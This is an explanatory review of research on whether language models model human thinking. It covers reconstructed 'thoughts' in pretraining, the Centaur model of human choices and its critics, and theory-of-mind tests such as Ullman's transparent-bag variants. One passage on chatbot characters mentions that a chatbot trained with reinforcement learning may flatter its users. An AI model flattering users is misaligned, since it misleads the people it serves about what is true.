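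Ruan and colleagues first tested whether such thoughts are useful, using only those from GPT-4o-mini. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on mathematical web text, for 8 billion tokens in every condition. All conditions except the one with fresh text started from the same 480 million tokens. The scores are percentages of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems.

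| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of fresh text | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Thoughts paired with their own passages | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Adding thoughts raised the MATH score more than fourfold and worked better than adding a large amount of new text. But a model trained on the thoughts next to unrelated passages kept about 17 of the 20 points gained on MATH. Most of that improvement seems to come from training on GPT-4o-mini's worked reasoning rather than from learning which thoughts lead to which text. On GSM8K, pairing thoughts with the right text accounted for about half of the gain.

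With BoLT, the model's MATH score kept rising for three rounds, and more candidates per passage led to better results. GSM8K scores fell in later rounds when the model had only a few worked examples as a guide, but not after it was trained specifically on such problems. Ruan and colleagues tried the method only on a small model and mostly on mathematics.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, extended the approach to law. They used a model to add thoughts to 150,000 excerpts from American court opinions and 150,000 from scientific and mathematical web pages. The thoughts were meant to sound like an expert at work, with hesitations, recalled rules, decisions and checks. For a mathematical proof that reads only "This is immediate from the definitions", the model added a thought that states the definitions and works through the proof.

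Researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters on excerpts from scientific texts and court opinions, with and without added thoughts, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The original model scored 65.8%. Training on the scientific excerpts alone raised the score to 67.3%, and adding thoughts raised it to 69.1%. On the hardest questions, the thoughts added about eight points in both fields. Adding thoughts to the court opinions even raised the score on science and mathematics questions, from 66.2% to 68.3%, which suggests that the model had learned something general about reasoning.

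### Useful thoughts need not be the writer's

In one of Ishibashi and colleagues' legal examples, a court explains that it will redact part of its decision because publishing it would put two companies at a competitive disadvantage. In the thought the model reconstructed, the judge searches for a justification and finds this one with an "Aha!" The court had already stated the reason, so the model only had to present it as a discovery. The real judge may have known it from the start, or taken the wording from an earlier order.

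Later work gives stronger reasons to doubt that the benefit depends on recovering what writers thought. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model simulate an expert reading each document, rather than reconstruct the writer's thinking. They placed the commentary after the document, where it could not help to predict the document's words. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of such text, scored 50.1% on GSM8K, compared with 19.2% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary text. They also tried a generator trained to work back from a finished answer to the thinking behind it, which did only marginally better overall than the reader's commentary. Commentary from a model with 1.5 billion parameters worked better than commentary from one with 7 billion, which would be surprising if the benefit depended on insight into the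 writers.

These tests mostly measured how well models solve problems, whereas Sutskever's argument was about predicting text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured prediction directly. They trained small models on 200 million tokens of real text, with up to 32 thoughts inserted in each document. They found that the thoughts improved prediction of general web text, though they note that Ruan and colleagues had found no improvement for mathematical web text. Without the thoughts, a model would have needed 1.8 times as much real text to predict new text equally well.

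But paraphrases also helped, with a corresponding figure of 1.48. The figure rose to 1.64 when Kim and colleagues joined all the paraphrases of a document into one long text, still without any reconstructed thoughts. Half of the thoughts' advantage over ordinary paraphrases might therefore come from the length of the documents. The thoughts also came from a much larger model, and the small models may have learned some of what it knew from them. Kim and colleagues were more concerned about this for thoughts than for paraphrases.

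Researchers have also tried to reconstruct the thinking behind a person's judgement instead of their prose. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used ratings that people had given to short stories and other texts without explaining why. A model reasoned its way to a rating for each text several times, and the researchers kept the first attempt that matched the human rating. Training on these attempts made other models agree more closely with human raters. But on a five-point scale, reasoning that ended in a random rating would match the human rating one time in five. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning resembles that of the raters, since nobody had recorded what the raters were thinking.

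### Different thoughts behind the same words

The diner's review can also show why good predictions do not settle which thoughts a model represents. Imagine a second model that has no notion of irony and instead separates diners who are about to praise the company they ate with from everyone else. It puts the chance of such a diner at 0.1, and gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.9 for them and 0.02 for the rest:

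0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108

If the sentence about the waiter raises the chance of such a diner to 0.49, the prediction becomes 0.451. Both of the second model's predictions match those of the model that tracks irony, but the two models imply different things about what the diner is thinking. More text would often separate them, since the second model should give a higher probability to "evening with old friends" coming next. In other cases, two accounts of the writer give every possible text the same probability, so no amount of text can decide between them, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

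Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, found a version of this problem in practice. They studied models that could solve simple problems, such as sorting a list or finding a path through a grid, by more than one strategy. Their aim was to split a trained model into a router r, which picks a strategy z for the problem x, and a generator g, which uses it to write the solution y:

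p(y | x) = ∫ r(z | x) g(y | x, z) dz

This is the earlier formula with an integral, because z can vary continuously. It has a trivial solution in which the generator ignores z and behaves exactly as the original model did. The outputs then match perfectly, so if training scores only the outputs, no other solution can do better. Standard training methods tended to reach this solution. They preserved the model's answers but left z with little or no connection to the strategies.

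Even before any attempt to split the model, its internal states contained information about strategies, and simple classifiers could often tell from them which strategy a solution followed. Altabaa and Lafferty then changed the training objective to emphasise tokens that the original model predicted poorly, because strategies tend to diverge at those points. With this change, z corresponded to the strategies, and the same value of z tended to produce the same strategy on different problems.

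A model may therefore produce perfect outputs without using a variable for the writer's thinking, and it may contain that information even if it doesn't use it. Altabaa and Lafferty could check their results because they had designed the tasks and knew the possible strategies, but nobody has a comparable list of the thoughts behind a restaurant review.

### Comparisons with people who report their thinking

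To test directly whether a model can reconstruct a writer's thoughts, researchers could record people thinking aloud as they write, give the model only the finished text, and compare its reconstruction with the recording. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, ran a related test on problem-solving. They used 630 remarks by ten students who had thought aloud while solving chemistry problems. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to produce the next one in the role of a novice.

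The model's remarks had little in common with the students' real ones. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.16, where 1 is the closest match, and rose only to 0.19 when the model also saw the problem and the tutor's feedback. Low scores are hard to interpret on their own, since two students might also say different things at the same step. The difference in style is clearer, because the model's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model laid out a solution to the whole problem. It also estimated students' chance of getting the next step right at 69% on average, but they got it right only about 36% of the time.

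Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn from polished solutions, which leave out hesitation and false starts. If so, the thoughts a model reconstructs from finished text are likely to be tidier than the writer's own. But this experiment deliberately used minimal instructions, and more detailed ones, or training on real recordings, might produce more lifelike remarks.

In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers to spend 40 minutes writing a short story. Whenever the engineers got stuck, they reported which of six mental processes they were engaged in, such as generating ideas, organising them or revising, for a total of 152 reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worse at identifying the process from the draft alone than when it also had a summary of the writer's typing, deletions and cursor movements.

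A draft may look the same whether the writer is about to continue or is rereading earlier sentences. Writers who reported setting goals had typically paused for 76 seconds beforehand, compared with 12 seconds for those who reported evaluating their text. These pauses don't appear in a finished story. The comparison may overstate how useful the typing record is, since the model also received descriptions of typical behaviour that Yoshida and colleagues had drawn from the same reports. The reports are also an imperfect record of thinking. One participant said that being prompted to report sometimes made them lose track of their thoughts.

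### Whose thoughts a chatbot would be modelling

A review has a human author whose thoughts a model might infer. In a chatbot conversation, a human also writes the user's messages, but the model itself produces the replies. If it does this by working out what some writer would put next, it is not obvious who that writer is.

One answer is that the writer is a character. The pseudonymous author janus popularised this view in the essay *Simulators* (2022), which distinguishes a language model from the characters it simulates. Andreas makes a similar distinction. He sees no reason to expect that a model trained on text by people who disagree will, as a whole, have beliefs of its own. He attributes beliefs only to the agents it models in a given context. His encyclopedia network could write like an A-type author without being one. On this view, when a chatbot writes "I think the marble is in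 the basket", the belief belongs to the assistant character, much as an opinion in a novel can belong to the narrator and not the novelist.

The assistant is an unusual character, as the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (2025). A model can learn about physicists or angry diners from what real ones have written. But when developers first had models write the part of a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, and the developers had described it only in outline, so the model had to fill in the rest. Sutskever's proposal to ask a model what an exceptionally wise person would do also relies on a character who doesn't exist.

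The Professor Smith result fits this view, since describing the person answering was enough to change how truthful the answers were. A false answer may therefore reflect who the model is imitating rather than what information the network contains. But the result came from a prompt, and a chatbot's character also depends on further training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded replies more likely whether or not they fit a single coherent character. A chatbot that flatters its users might be simulating a flatterer, or it might have learned rewarded phrases without simulating any character, and its replies could be the same in both cases.

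Even if the assistant is a simulated character, modeling real people is still useful to the network, because a helpful assistant's reply depends on what the user wants and knows. When the office worker asks where to catch Luis before his meeting, the network would need to keep three points of view apart: hers, the assistant's, and that of Luis, who still thinks the meeting is in room 4.

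## Predicting human choices and explaining human thinking

A restaurant review comes with no record of what the diner was thinking, so a model's inference about the diner's thoughts is hard to check. Psychology experiments offer a better test, because researchers design many of them so that different ways of thinking lead to different choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on the records of 160 experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment where they could compare the two. Critics accept that Centaur predicts choices well but deny that it explains how people think.

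### From an experiment to a prediction

The records form a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in tasks involving memory, learning, gambling and planning. Binz and colleagues converted each experiment into text by hand. Each text begins with the instructions and then lists what one participant saw and did in a session. In one task, people had to press a button when they saw one colour and do nothing when they saw another. In a typical line, the second colour appears and the participant presses X after 381 milliseconds. Special brackets mark the X as a choice.

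Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and trained only a set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training penalized prediction errors only on the tokens for people's choices, so Centaur learned to predict what a participant would do next, given the instructions and the session so far.

The score is the average, over all choices, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69. On participants held out of the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, equivalent to a typical probability of 64% for the person's choice. The specialised models scored 0.56, or 57%.

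Many of these specialised models consist of a few equations. The Rescorla-Wagner model, for example, describes how people learn which of two slot machines pays better:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value a person currently gives a machine, r is the latest reward and α is the learning rate. If V is 0.5 and α is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises V to 0.75, and a reward of 0 after that lowers it to 0.375. A second equation describes how people become more likely to choose the machine with the higher value. Together, the equations are a theory of a mental process because they specify what people keep track of and how experience changes it.

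Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a version of the two-step task with a different story. In the training version, participants choose a spaceship that takes them to one of two planets, where they look for treasure. The new version used magic carpets instead. Another experiment added a third option to a gambling task that had two in the training data, and a third experiment tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 did not cover.

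| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The specialised models were at some disadvantage because they used a single set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately. For the three-option task, the parameters came from the two-option task. But Centaur also improved on Llama in every row, so training on human choices taught it something that carried over to new tasks.

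### Response times and brain scans

Two further results seem to bring Centaur closer to human thinking. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are less certain which option to choose. Binz and colleagues measured Centaur's uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions, which is 1 bit when two options are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one has a 90% probability. A statistical model based on this entropy accounted for 87% of the variance in nearly 4 million human response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models.

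*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) replies that the entropy comes from the same probabilities as the predicted choices. A model that predicts choices well will also tend to be uncertain about the same choices as people, so the result adds little independent evidence. The result also doesn't measure Centaur's own response time, which depends on the hardware.

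Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task to test how well the models' internal states predicted activity in each brain region. Centaur's states were better predictors than Llama's. In a second set of scans, of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was small and not statistically significant in any single layer.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that this method fits a separate regression for every person and brain region. They think it mainly detects task information that both the brain and the network must contain. If both register whether the last choice led to treasure, activity in one will help predict activity in the other, even if they use that information differently.

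### What a matching process would look like

The two-step task shows how choices can provide evidence about the process that produced them. Participants choose between two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. Suppose a participant takes the red ship, lands on the planet it rarely reaches and finds treasure. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will take the red ship again, but someone who plans will switch to the blue ship, which usually goes to that planet. The two strategies are hard to tell apart most of the time, but they lead to different choices after a rare flight.

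Binz and colleagues had Centaur do this task on its own, with its own choices added to the text instead of a person's. Some runs looked like planning, some like repetition and some like a mixture, as in people. This is better evidence of a similar process than a low prediction penalty, because the runs also showed the ways people fall short of the best strategy. But Centaur was trained on records of people behaving in these ways, so it could have learned the patterns without the process behind them.

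Another test is whether a model of the human process responds to memory load as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues cite research showing that when people have to hold other information in mind, they plan less in the two-step task and repeat rewarded choices more. People can keep about three or four items in working memory, but Centaur has the whole session in its context at every step. A model of the human process should also make errors similar to people's, take longer on the decisions that take people longer, and change its behaviour when the instructions change.

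Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests of this kind. Their own tests produced results very unlike human ones. According to a news report by O'Grady (2025), quoted on the blog ArnoldIT, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. The researchers could also prompt it to give a reaction time of 1 millisecond. The memory result is more informative because any reaction time Centaur gives is predicted text, as Orr and colleagues note, not a measurement of how long it took to respond.

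### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

A model can predict each choice well without being able to behave like a person for a whole session. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that knows only this habit has an average penalty of

−(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.50

This is well below the 0.69 expected from guessing, even though the program has no information about rewards. But when it plays by itself, it keeps repeating the same choice, with occasional random switches.

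Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, looked for this weakness in Centaur. In one task, the first of two slot machines paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%. After 50 trials, the odds were reversed. People typically notice and switch within several trials. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simulated player that followed the Rescorla-Wagner equation. But when the two models played for themselves, Llama adapted more like that player. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the first machine after it had stopped paying well.

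In another task, participants chose between two slot machines. The experimenter made the first four choices for them, and they then had either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as much as people in this task and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues checked how often it chose the better machine, and found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. So a model can match people's average earnings without reproducing the pattern that the experiment was designed to reveal.

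The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants use feedback to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept applying old rules and failed to stay with current ones much more often than people do.

### Removing and changing the instructions

If Centaur relies on habits in people's choices, it should still predict those choices well without a description of the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it still beat specialised models under this condition. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the record of earlier choices. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the order of people's choices.

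Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on modified versions of the four tasks where it had done best. In one condition they removed the instructions, and in another they removed everything except the choices. In a third, they replaced the instructions with a command to always output J. They measured how well Centaur predicted the human participants' choices in each condition.

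Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or was told to output J, and on two tasks when it was given only the choices. It did significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition, so it used some of the information that Liu and Ding had removed. They nevertheless concluded that it does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

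The condition with only the choices supports this most clearly, because its text doesn't describe a task. The order to output J is harder to interpret. Centaur was trained to predict what participants would do, not to obey instructions, and the rest of the text showed a participant who did not always press J. A person asked to predict that participant's next choice might reasonably ignore the order too. A better test would compare Centaur with people who had received the altered instructions.

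Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that the results shifted the burden of proof but did not refute the wider research programme, because they covered only four tasks.

### Behaviour without cognition

Orr and colleagues think that even perfect predictions would not have brought Centaur closer to a theory of the mind. They describe it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". In their view, a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, as the Rescorla-Wagner equation does, and Centaur proposes none.

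They argue that a theory should rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a network trained on records of such memories could learn to predict them. Binz and colleagues report a result that seems to count against this argument. In one study, participants predicted the moves of either human players or an artificial agent. In the participants' role, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves but only 35% of the artificial agent's, which was similar to the original human results. This suggests that the finished model is specific to humans in some respects, but the same training method could still have produced a model of some other creature.

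Orr and colleagues also argue that psychologists would have learned little if Centaur had failed. The cause could have been the training data, the network's design or any of its billions of parameters, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind. They add that people and Centaur did not really do the same task. In the two-colour experiment, 463 people watched a screen, while Centaur read a description. Nobody has checked whether people given only the text would respond the same way.

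Da Pelo and colleagues say that Centaur's creators treat similar behaviour as a sign of similar cognition without defending functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, and not by what it is made of. Matching only the inputs and outputs would not satisfy even the usual form of functionalism, since it leaves out the relations between internal states. Similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms, so an aeroplane's engines do not explain how a bird flies.

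To put a number on the difference, they scored Centaur from 0 to 1 on structure, generality and performance in the two-step task, counting structure for half of the total:

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

The low score for structure is debatable. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for planning because it has no explicit component that stores the odds of reaching each planet. But a network could represent those odds in its internal states, and they did not check whether Centaur does.

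Da Pelo and colleagues also tested five general-purpose models that had not been trained on human choices, giving them a file that described the task's reward scheme. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, not far from Centaur's 0.51. When they removed the current trial's reward from the file for two of the models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about as bad as guessing. Participants do not know the reward before they choose, so this experiment is weak evidence that Centaur's training was unnecessary.

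### Using predictions to find a theory

The argument over mechanisms matters less if Centaur is a tool for finding theories and not a theory itself. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), all six of whom helped create Centaur, take this position in *Toward an automated science of the mind*. They acknowledge that such models may rely on shortcuts and produce plausible behaviour "for the wrong reasons". They propose using the models to generate hypotheses, testing the models with tasks designed to expose shortcuts, and checking promising findings on people.

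Binz and colleagues had already tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, approved of them. They gave the records to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They turned this hypothesis into a formal model and looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the formal model did. In these cases, people had chosen a product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert approved of it.

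They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two counts. The first counts the experts' approvals as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable, and the second counts every approval as 1. The first has weight σ and the second 1 − σ. Suppose only the best expert approves of product A, and only the two least reliable approve of B. With σ at 0.7, A scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1 and B scores 0.7 × 0.375 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.86, so people should tend to choose A. The revised model fitted the data about as well as Centaur, scoring 71.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The strict rule scored 181.7.

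Psychologists can read this model, dispute it and test it on new people, whether or not Centaur works like a human mind. But the model does not show how people made their choices. Binz and colleagues took the result as evidence that people combine two simple rules rather than weighing up all the ratings. With σ at 0.7, however, the formula is equivalent to adding up the four experts' approvals with weights of 1, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.39, so someone who used these weights would make the same choices as someone who combined the two rules.

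### Comparing choices with spoken thoughts

One way to distinguish such accounts is to ask people to think aloud. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 4, 6 and 8, one player might work backwards from 12 × 2, while another tries sums until they find (4 + 8) × (6 − 4). They would reach the same answer but say different things along the way. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing this game. They used software to transcribe and analyse what the players said, work that had previously been too laborious for large studies.

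Such recordings can change which theory researchers reach. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) describes an automated search for models of how people make decisions. When the search used people's spoken thoughts as well as their choices, it produced models that predicted better and had a different structure. Orr and colleagues had criticised the Centaur study for leaving out this kind of data.

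*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) also collected human and machine reasoning on the same problems. In the study, 236 people thought aloud while solving up to 13 of 30 problems that needed no specialist knowledge, which produced 1,346 usable transcripts. Fifteen models each wrote one reasoning trace per problem. People solved only about 38% of the problems, so the collection includes many examples of flawed human reasoning. These are useful because models may produce tidier reasoning than people do, as Borchers and colleagues found with chemistry students.

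The median problem has 45 human transcripts, so researchers can check whether a model's trace falls within the normal range of human approaches. A close match would show only that the texts are similar, because people sometimes misreport their own reasons and a model's trace may not contain the steps that produced its answer.

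## Tests that use stories about what people believe

In the false-belief task, as in the two-step task, different ways of thinking lead to different answers. The task needs only words, so researchers could give it to language models with little adaptation. Within a few years, the best models went from failing such stories to matching adults on several kinds of test. Researchers have since argued about what the scores mean, mostly by testing models on altered versions of the stories.

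### How the tests are built and scored

False-belief stories come in two main forms. In the unexpected-transfer form, which includes the Sally-Anne story, someone moves an object while a character is away. In the unexpected-contents form, a container's contents don't match its label or appearance, as when a crayon box is full of sweets, and the question is what a newcomer will think is inside. Each question has one right answer, and researchers either read the model's reply or compare the probabilities it gives to the two candidate words.

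A second-order test asks about a belief about a belief. Suppose Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble, and Anne doesn't notice her. Sally will look in the box, but Anne will expect her to look in the basket. Higher-order tests add more layers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests models on a story where they have to judge whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. Such questions also test memory, so the test includes questions about facts from the same story. A reader who fails both kinds may simply have lost track of the plot.

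In a faux pas test, a speaker says something awkward without realising it. For example, a guest tells her host that the cake is dry, unaware that he baked it. The reader has to notice the blunder and explain it, which requires tracking both what the guest didn't know and how the host will feel.

In Francesca Happé's Strange Stories test, from 1994, the test-taker explains why a character said or did something. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) quotes a story in which the Red army captures a clever soldier from the Blue army and asks him where his side's tanks are. His captors know he will want to lie. The tanks are in the mountains, and he says so. An answer gets two points if it explains that he expects his captors not to believe him and to search elsewhere. It gets one point if it mentions only that he wants to save the tanks or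 mislead the enemy, and none if it misses the bluff, for example by saying that he was scared.

### The first high scores

The psychologist Michal Kosinski ran the best-known early study. In the first version, from February 2023, GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the false-belief tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists this result as comparable to a nine-year-old's. The final version, published in 2024, used 40 tasks. Keller and Eisenmann report that a research assistant wrote them without knowing the hypothesis.

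The final version also had much stricter scoring. Each task contained a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task, so it could not succeed by always naming the place where the character left the object. This is a severe standard. If a model answered each version correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only

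0.9⁸ = 0.43

of the tasks. Under this scoring, GPT-3.5 solved about 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%. According to Babarczy and colleagues, Kosinski compared GPT-4's result with that of six-year-olds. The comparison relied on earlier studies of children, who had not taken these 40 tasks.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a range of tests to people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on many of them, including the Strange Stories, but it was weaker on the faux pas stories. Llama 2 seemed to have an advantage on those, but follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 was inclined to say that speakers did not know something, which is the correct answer in every faux pas story.

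Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) compared language models with adults on questions about higher-order beliefs. GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and did better than the adults on sixth-order questions. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, came close to the adult level overall.

### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023) replied to Kosinski's first results within weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, he changed a detail or two in stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. When GPT-3.5 had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

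Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label should no longer mislead her. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. Other changes had just as little effect.

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
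| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

These failures count against the earlier scores because they help distinguish two explanations for those scores. GPT-3.5 might have worked out what Sam could know, or it might have learned that characters in this kind of story believe the label. Both explanations predict "chocolate" for the original story, so more successes on similar stories would not show which is right. They predict different answers for the transparent bag, and GPT-3.5 gave the answer the second one predicts.

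Ullman compares this to a machine that correctly answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 and then fails on 213 × 261. It scores above 99%, but the failure suggests it memorised small products rather than learning to multiply.

Passing the altered story is weak evidence that a system models beliefs unless it also passes the original. Sam's belief about the transparent bag should be true, so a system with no notion of belief would give the right answer by reporting the contents.

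Ullman made similar changes to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket. But when Ullman had both men leave and come back, and asked where Mark thought the cat was, the model gave "basket" a probability of 99%, even though Mark had put the cat in the box himself. This error is harder to attribute to missing knowledge than the one about the bag, since it doesn't involve any facts about plastic or labels.

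The results from the bag story are a little less clear than the table suggests. Given a statement that Sam was delighted with her find, and then "She loves eating" to complete, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" over "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported a failure here too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which made the model prefer "chocolate". Because a single space can reverse an answer, a pass or a failure on one story is not very informative.

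Natalie Shapira and colleagues therefore tested models on a larger set of transparent-container stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the models usually chose the answer that matched the label.

Ullman chose not to publish a large collection of altered stories because developers could train a model on it until it passed. He expected later models to pass anyway, but argued that people could still trust the tests for children and doubt them for machines, because people have other reasons for thinking that children reason about minds.

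### Stories generated to be hard

Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2024) automated the search for failures with a program called ExploreToM. It builds stories out of simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone about it, and records who knows what, which determines the right answer to each question. The program searches for sequences of actions that lead a given model to answer incorrectly, and a language model then turns the plots into more natural prose. In the worst cases, GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none.

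These scores show that a search could readily find stories with simple actions that models failed on, even when those models had good results on standard tests. They don't measure how often models fail on ordinary stories, because the search favoured the kinds of story that models had got wrong. Training a model on the generated stories also raised its score on an older false-belief benchmark by 27 percentage points. This fits Ullman's worry, since the gain could reflect better tracking of beliefs or just more practice with this type of story.

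### What later models get right

De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, and ran Claude both with and without a reasoning trace. The models made one mistake in total on the first-order and second-order Sally-Anne stories, and solved nearly all the Strange Stories.

To reduce the chance that the models had trained on Ullman's stories, de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones based on the same changes. In one, Jake finds a see-through box of toys labelled "nike shoes". The models with reasoning traces mostly solved this. In another, Jake puts toys in a box and writes "nike shoes" on it. Without a trace, Claude answered that he would believe the box contained shoes, because the label would "override his memory". When the researchers asked why, it switched to the opposite answer and gave several good reasons for it. With a trace, Claude answered correctly the first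 time.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that traces make models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but do not give them a new ability. Claude's reversal fits this view, although the question "Why?" may have hinted that something was wrong.

The models still did poorly on two kinds of story. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Adu comes back and enters the room, and the question is where he will look for the flower. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues marked the answer wrong because Adu would see the flower as he came in. All the models scored zero on this story. On a similar one with transparent containers, GPT-5 got half marks and the other models scored zero.

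The researchers suggest that a reader has to picture the room to notice what Adu can see. But the stories may also be unclear. In Ullman's version, John "looks around the room". The new version leaves this out but includes the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A person might reasonably answer that Adu would head for the chest. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people, so their results can't show whether the models' answer is unusual.

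Scores reproduced from another group's tests give clearer evidence of a weakness. The benchmark contains rewritten stories in the style of Sally-Anne. In some stories the character has a false belief, and in others a true one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
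| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini are reasoning models. A system that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100 on the false-belief questions and zero on the rest, and o3-mini's scores were close to that. If researchers had reported only the false-belief score, o3-mini would have looked almost perfect. Kosinski guards against this by requiring a model to also pass the matched true-belief stories.

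Babarczy and colleagues compared GPT-4o and four older or smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3) with 30 university students. The tests used Strange Stories and stories about physical events and animals. The researchers made some versions harder by removing hints, such as the statement that a prisoner will certainly lie. Other versions had added distractions, such as the prisoner having a concussion.

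GPT-4o did about as well as the students overall. Removing the hints significantly lowered the scores of the other four models, but not those of GPT-4o or the students. Irrelevant details lowered the scores of the students and the other four models, but not GPT-4o's. Some stories were about invented animals, such as "floots" that climb mountains and pass out from lack of oxygen, so general knowledge was little help. On these, the students averaged 1.52 points out of 2 and GPT-4o 1.43.

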